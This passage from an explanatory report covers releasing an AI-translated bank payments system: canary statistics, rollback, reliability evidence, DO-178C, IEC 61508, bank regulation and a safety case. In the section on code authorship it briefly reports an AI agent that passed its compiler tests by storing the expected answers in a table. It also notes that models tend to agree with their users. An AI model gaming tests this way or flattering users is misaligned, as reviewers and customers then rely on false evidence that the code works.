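Suppose customers send the service 1,000 requests a second, including balance enquiries, and the new version has a bug that strikes one request in 100,000. A canary with 1% of the traffic receives 10 requests a second, so the bug strikes once every 10,000 seconds on average. The chance that it has not appeared after *t* seconds is

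P(not seen) = e^(−*t*/10,000)

The probability of missing the bug falls to 5% when *t* = 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 seconds. The canary therefore has to run for about 8.3 hours to have a 95% chance of encountering the bug.

| Share of traffic | Time for a 95% chance of meeting the bug | Requests lost in five minutes if the new version doesn't work at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 hours | 3,000 |
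| 10% | 50 minutes | 30,000 |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 150,000 |
| 100% | 5 minutes | 300,000 |

A staged release starts with a small share of traffic to limit the harm from severe bugs, which show up within seconds. The share then grows in steps because a small share is slow to reveal rare bugs.

A bug can also occur during the canary run without anyone noticing. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, such as a dropped connection. In 8.3 hours the canary receives 300,000 requests, of which about 300 fail this way, with a standard deviation of about 17. The bug adds three failures. The canary would have to run for more than three months before the bug raised the total by three standard deviations. The bank should therefore count each kind of error separately and raise an alarm for any kind that the old version never produced. A wrong fee produces no error, so the bank can find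 it only by comparing the new version's results with the old version's, as in a parallel run.

A canary can miss a bug triggered by peak load. An 8.3-hour canary that starts at six in the evening ends soon after two in the morning, well before the noon peak. A full-day canary may still miss the bug. Suppose the new version locks part of the shared database for too long, and the service stalls when servers running that version send the database more than 900 requests a second. At peak, those servers send 10 requests a second during the canary and 500 at the 50% stage. The service stalls at the first peak after the full release, when the bank may already have stopped watching closely. Microsoft's faulty update also went out in stages over several weeks.

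Races between two requests are similarly hard to catch. If the load balancer assigns requests at random, both requests reach a 1% canary one time in 10,000. A race that would happen once an hour after full release would then appear about once in 14 months. Assigning 1% of the *customers* to the canary is better for races within one account, because both of a canary customer's requests reach the new version. The same race would then appear about once in 100 hours.

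The bank can bring one canary server to its normal peak load by sending it more work than its neighbours. This reveals faults that depend on the load of a single server, but not those that depend on many new servers sharing a database. The bank needs a load test before the release, with every server on the new version, to find those. Each large step of the release should also last through a daily peak, and the final step through the end of a month, with the old version ready to restore.

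### Rollback when the data have changed

Rolling back is easy if a program stores no data, because the load balancer sends requests to the old version again. But the payments program stores data, so the old version has to be able to read whatever the new one has written.

Suppose a new version stores the end dates of standing orders with four-digit years, while the old one expects two digits. If the bank converts the database on the day of the release, the old version can no longer run on it. To keep the way back open, the bank can spread the change over several releases:

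1. Add a second field for the four-digit year. The program writes both fields and reads the old one.
2. Fill in the new field for existing orders and check that the two agree.
3. Switch to reading the new field, but keep writing both.
4. After some weeks without trouble, stop writing the old field and delete it.

The bank can return to the previous version at any time before step 4, but until then the program can't make full use of the new format. For example, a standing order for a 40-year mortgage ends in 2066, which the old field stores as "66" and the old version reads as 1966. The new version has to refuse such orders until step 4, or the bank has to list them and handle them by hand after a rollback.

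The move from the mainframe, called the *cutover*, is harder because the old and new systems usually have separate databases. If the bank keeps the COBOL system as a fallback but doesn't update its data, then at 50 payments a second the fallback will be missing about 13 million payments after three days, and the bank can't switch back to it without losing them.

The new system therefore has to convert each new record to the old format and copy it back to the old system. The copying delay is the RPO of a rollback. The old system must record the payments without sending them to the clearing house a second time. Only one of the two systems may accept customer payments at any moment, or the bank has a split brain. The bank should also compare the balances every night, because a conversion mistake would otherwise go unnoticed until the bank needed the fallback.

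Copying data back to the old system also copies wrong results. If the new program has charged 0.38 instead of 0.37 on two million payments, the old system will hold two million wrong fees, and a rollback only prevents further ones. To correct the existing fees, the bank can run the commands through the old program on a separate copy of the data, starting from the balances at the cutover, and post the differences. This requires a record of the commands. A rollback also can't recover money already sent to another bank, so the bank has to ask for its return.

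Moving customers in groups reduces both problems. If the first group holds 1% of the accounts, a bad week affects only those accounts, and the data to be copied back is small enough for people to inspect. TSB moved most of its operations over a single weekend, so the new platform's faults affected nearly all its customers at once. As with cells, payments between groups have to change two databases, and here that requires extra code that the bank later discards.

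To keep the fallback, the bank has to pay for the mainframe and the people who can run it. The fallback also becomes less reliable if nobody uses it, so the bank should practise the rollback before the cutover and again in the weeks after it, and time it against the RTO. It should also decide beforehand which measurements will trigger a rollback and who gives the order. Rolling back a security patch is a harder decision because it reopens the vulnerability. The bank then has to block the attack in some other way, such as switching off the affected function, until a corrected patch is ready.

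## How much evidence is enough: failure-rate targets, safety standards and regulators

Rollback limits the harm from a bad version, but the bank must still decide before launch whether the payments program is good enough. The most direct evidence would be a long test without a failure, which is feasible for modest failure-rate targets but infeasible for the strictest ones.

### Three divided by the failure rate

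The canary calculation in the previous section works here too. If a program fails at random, λ times an hour on average, a failure-free test of *t* hours rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which such a run would have had a probability below 5%. At the borderline,

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Failure rate to rule out | Where the figure comes from | Failure-free test needed |
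|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | The payments server in the running example | 4 months |
| One in 100,000 hours | Upper limit for the lowest integrity level in industrial control | 34 years |
| One in 100 million hours | Upper limit for the highest integrity level | 34,000 years |
| One in a billion hours | Catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems | 342,000 years |

The airliner target is less excessive than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the test to 34 years, which is still too long.

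Evidence about wrong amounts is much easier for the bank to collect, because each payment is a separate trial and the new program's answer can be compared with the old COBOL program's. If the two programs agree on three million payments, the bank can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than one in a million. At 50 payments a second, that test takes 17 hours. But the result applies only to payments like those in the test.

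### Why debugging, a good record and proof don't close the gap

Engineers who repair each fault as it appears can try to predict a program's failure rate by extrapolating from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on six experimental programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They assumed that every repair would keep reducing the failure rate by the same factor. Even so, finding the last fault that had to be repaired to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

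They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can run quickly in tests. If an input arrives once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough for the same target. A bank's daily interest calculation might qualify, if testers have a way to determine the right answer for each test.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why successive repairs improve reliability less and less. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. This matters for generated code because rewriting it takes so little effort. If a model rewrites the payments program every week,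 no version accumulates more than a week of failure-free running.

Their main argument concerns what an observer may believe after a perfect test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To end up believing in a median of a million hours after a test of 1,000, the observer must have believed in roughly a million from the start.

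Such a strong starting belief could come from the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it succeeds next time. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has an 8% chance of missing its target, even if it resembles the earlier ones. Combining a good record with a good test helps, but not dramatically.

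Proof is the other candidate, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that any real problem was small and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. That now looks too pessimistic for a function like `withdraw`. Their deeper objection still holds, because a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If the bank is 99% sure the description is right, it has to allow for a 1% chance that the guarantee is void, even if the proof is flawless. Proof is still very useful to a bank, but it is not enough by itself for a target of one in a billion.

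Designers can instead avoid needing such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible. The rest of the safety has to come from separate protection, such as the simple monitor in a Simplex design.

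### What DO-178C requires

Aviation authorities accept *DO-178C* as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It sets no failure rate for software. An earlier edition, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, explained that available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed to the level required". Instead, the standard prescribes the work developers must do, and requires more of it when a failure would do more harm.

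| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, checked independently | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

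"Independently" means that someone other than the author does the checking. The last column is called *structural coverage*. The `withdraw` function approves a payment if the account holds enough money and the daily limit allows it. Two tests, one approved and one refused for lack of money, cover both outcomes of this decision, but neither would reveal a mistake in the limit. Level A adds a third test, in which the account holds enough money but the limit forbids the payment.

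*Traceability* links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and all code back to a requirement. Testers write the tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test has reached. Such code means that a test or requirement is missing, or that nobody asked for the code. Traceability is therefore a good defence against a model that adds an unrequested retry loop.

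*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the limit of one failure in a billion hours as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds. That overstates what aviation does, since Littlewood and Strigini note that the figure excluded software faults. *Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. That claim depends on counting the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as faults of system design. Their flight-control software did what its requirements specified, and no AI-written code was involved. The record is still impressive, but the credit belongs to the whole practice of building aircraft and not just to the checklist.

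### IEC 61508 and industrial control

*IEC 61508* is the general standard for safety functions in industry, such as a shutdown system in a chemical plant. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), it covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment, and it works by quantifying risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. Each safety function gets a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 at most one in 100 million.

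Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that fails from wear. For software, the standard mainly recommends techniques, more strongly at higher levels. One of these is statistical testing, which is subject to the limit derived above. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing at SIL 4, while another states that the testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

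### If the model is an unqualified tool

*DO-330*, a companion to DO-178C, describes how to *qualify* a tool, which means collecting enough evidence that engineers can rely on the tool's output without checking it. The strictest qualification applies to a tool that writes Level A code, because the tool could put a fault directly into the aircraft's software. A tool that only looks for faults needs less evidence, since the worst it can do is miss one.

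A tool doesn't need qualification if people or qualified tools check everything it produces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), applied this principle to AI in a September paper. It said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but that others do, to a degree that matches the risk. An unqualified model may therefore write aircraft code, but developers can't skip any checks because a model wrote it. The model saves them only the work of writing the code, and at Level A most of the work is checking. IEC 61508 has a similar rule for tools that contribute to the running program. If developers have no evidence that such a tool meets its specification, they have to control the effects of its faults in some other way.

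Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded-software company Wind River, doubts in the slides *AI-Based Tooling* that a model could be qualified under the present standard. Models give probabilistic results, nobody can fully explain how they reach them, and their rates of missed faults and false alarms are hard to estimate. Charrier concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. Randomness is a weaker objection to a model that writes code than to one that approves it, because code stays the same once written and anyone can test it. An approval is poor evidence if the model might have rejected the same code on another run.

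Charrier's first example of a useful task is having AI work out what existing code is for and write the requirements, as a team might want to do for an undocumented COBOL system. Because the model derives the requirements from the code itself, every line will trace to a requirement, and traceability can no longer expose code that nobody wanted. A person who knows the business therefore has to confirm the requirements first.

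Wei and Zhu (2026) argue in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that code accepted with minimal review cannot be certified under either standard. In their alternative, FORGE, a model drafts Java code and a chain of established modelling and verification tools checks it, without requiring the developer to read the formal models. They call the resulting evidence a step toward certification.

### Rules for banks

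Financial regulators mostly assume that systems will fail and ask what happens next, so they avoid the problem of proving a tiny failure rate. The EU's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, a bank's board carries final responsibility for the risks of its computer systems. The bank must:

- test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year;
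- record, test and approve every change, with a plan for backing out of it;
- set recovery time and recovery point objectives;
- report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as one, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

DORA also governs dependence on outside technology suppliers. A company that provides a coding model as an online service probably counts as one, so a bank should expect to list it and assess the risk of losing the service.

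British rules require banks to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. An impact tolerance resembles an RTO but covers the whole service the customer receives. TSB's correct balances would have done little to help it comply with such a rule, because customers could not reach them.

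Neither set of rules exempts generated code or singles it out. A bank that has replaced its core system with a translation should still add to its list a scenario in which the same fault appears in every copy of the program on payday. In that scenario, the bank can stay within its tolerance only if it has a fallback that does not share the fault.

### What authorities have stated about generated code

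Cybersecurity agencies have been the most direct in their warnings. In March 2026, senior technical staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that *vibe coding*, in which people describe a program and accept what a model writes, poses an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present. The agency's reasons, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, are that the code can be unreliable, hard to maintain and prone to security flaws. The staff also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm", Computer Weekly reports.

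The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026) is more practical. It recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk increases, from prototypes without sensitive data up to code that supports critical infrastructure. The levels of DO-178C are based on the same idea. The guidance also recommends asking models neutral questions, because they tend to agree with their users and their agreement doesn't prove that the code is right.

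Most official work on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs inside an aircraft or assists a controller, rather than AI-generated code. EASA's first proposal for AI rules, from November 2025, covers systems that learn from data. It leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper for comment that adds further AI techniques and more autonomous uses. The September paper's passage on tools comes closest to addressing generated code, but it doesn't name code generators or explain what "fully" verified means for a million lines. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA wanted AI treated as a tool within the existing safety rules, with responsibility clearly assigned to people.

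More specific rules may follow. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, whose appendix covers classifying and qualifying AI tools.

Financial authorities have concentrated on how firms use AI in general. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) collects examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes its purpose as helping firms apply the existing rules. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 addresses devices that contain AI but leaves open how to treat ordinary device software written by a model. Manufacturers can fall back on IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, whose requirements depend on how severely a failure could harm someone.

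Authorities disagree with some engineers about the human in the loop. Charrier treats it as the safeguard until better standards arrive, while EASA considers a person's presence alone insufficient. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability matters more. A reviewer who approves 3,000 lines of code in a morning is formally in the loop but provides neither a real safeguard nor real accountability. The two views are compatible if the accountable person has the time and knowledge to refuse the code.

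### Does it matter who wrote the code?

On one view, who or what wrote the code doesn't matter once it has been fully verified. A wrong fee costs the customer the same whoever wrote the line, and a checked proof is equally valid for any author. Compilers are a precedent, since they generate nearly all the machine code in aircraft and usually aren't qualified themselves, because engineers check the result. EASA's position on independently verified tools fits this view, and FORGE goes further by not requiring developers to work with formal models.

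The opposing view is that the standards implicitly rely on developers who understand what they wrote. For example, developers often have to decide something that no requirement settles, such as making the program wait 30 seconds for the clearing house. DO-178C requires them to record the decision as a *derived requirement* and pass it to the safety engineers. A person who chose 30 seconds knows that it was a choice. A model can list its choices, but a reviewer can't easily tell what the list leaves out. Relying on tests also assumes that the author isn't working only to pass them, which wasn't true of the agent that stored the answers to its compiler tests in a table.

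Probably the best argument for this side comes from Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote decades before AI coding. Since no test can demonstrate the highest reliability, trust in certified software rests partly on the good record of earlier software built in the same way by human teams. When a model writes the code, it is uncertain whether that record still applies, even if the project meets all 71 objectives.

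The first view is right in principle, and nearly right in practice for a function as small as `withdraw`. For a million lines, verification is never complete, and the code's origin is evidence about the faults that remain. The less the bank has been able to check, the more the origin should count. The same reasoning would apply to a million lines from an unknown contractor. It also means the objection can weaken if enough generated programs run for years in less critical roles and someone keeps honest records of their failures.

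### A safety case for the payments program

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. British regulators have long required one for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants. Banks don't have to write one, but Britain's resilience rules require a self-assessment that could take the same form. A bank's argument would be about dependable payments more than physical safety.

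The top claim for the running example could be "With five replicas and the old system on standby, the new payments service will be available 99.99% of the time, lose no confirmed payment, pay no request twice, and get fewer than one amount in a million wrong." It depends on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The amounts are right | Three months of comparison with the old program, an explanation for every difference, a signed decision on rounding | Dates and products that did not occur in those months |
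| The service pays no request twice and loses no confirmed payment | A proof of `withdraw`, a model check of the design, tests with crashes and lost messages | The clearing house may fail to ignore a duplicate |
| The service survives the loss of a server | 300 forced failovers at peak load without a failure | Several servers may fail together |
| The live program is the one that the bank checked | The release tool's record of approvals and of the program's fingerprint | Someone may change a setting on a live server |
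| A fault in every copy does not stop payments for long | Timed rollbacks to the COBOL system, a monitor with a few firm rules | See below |

The figure of 300 failovers comes from the rule of three. If none of them fails, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

The fifth sub-claim is the weakest. If we generously allow faults shared by all the copies to use the full 53 minutes of downtime a year that 99.99% availability permits, the amount of evidence the bank needs depends on how quickly it can detect such a fault and roll back.

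| Time to notice and roll back | Such outages allowed | Trouble-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 26 a year | 6 weeks |
| 10 minutes | 5 a year | 7 months |
| 2 hours | One every 27 months | 7 years |

The bank can't observe seven years of operation before launch, but it can practise a ten-minute rollback and move customers over in groups for seven months. Only operation under full load with every server on the new version counts in full, so time spent running only the early groups counts for less. The calculation also covers only faults that stop the service, not those that produce wrong fees.

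This evidence no longer holds once the bank switches off the mainframe, because the bank can then roll back only to an earlier version of the generated program, which may contain the same fault. After each large rewrite by the model, the bank must also start collecting evidence for the first and fifth sub-claims again. It should therefore decide in advance which changes require it to reassess which parts of the case.

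The people who write a safety case usually want the launch to go ahead, and they may leave out the risks, as TSB's two-page summary did. The bank should appoint someone outside the project to look for flaws in the case, starting with the fifth sub-claim, and give that person the authority to postpone the launch.
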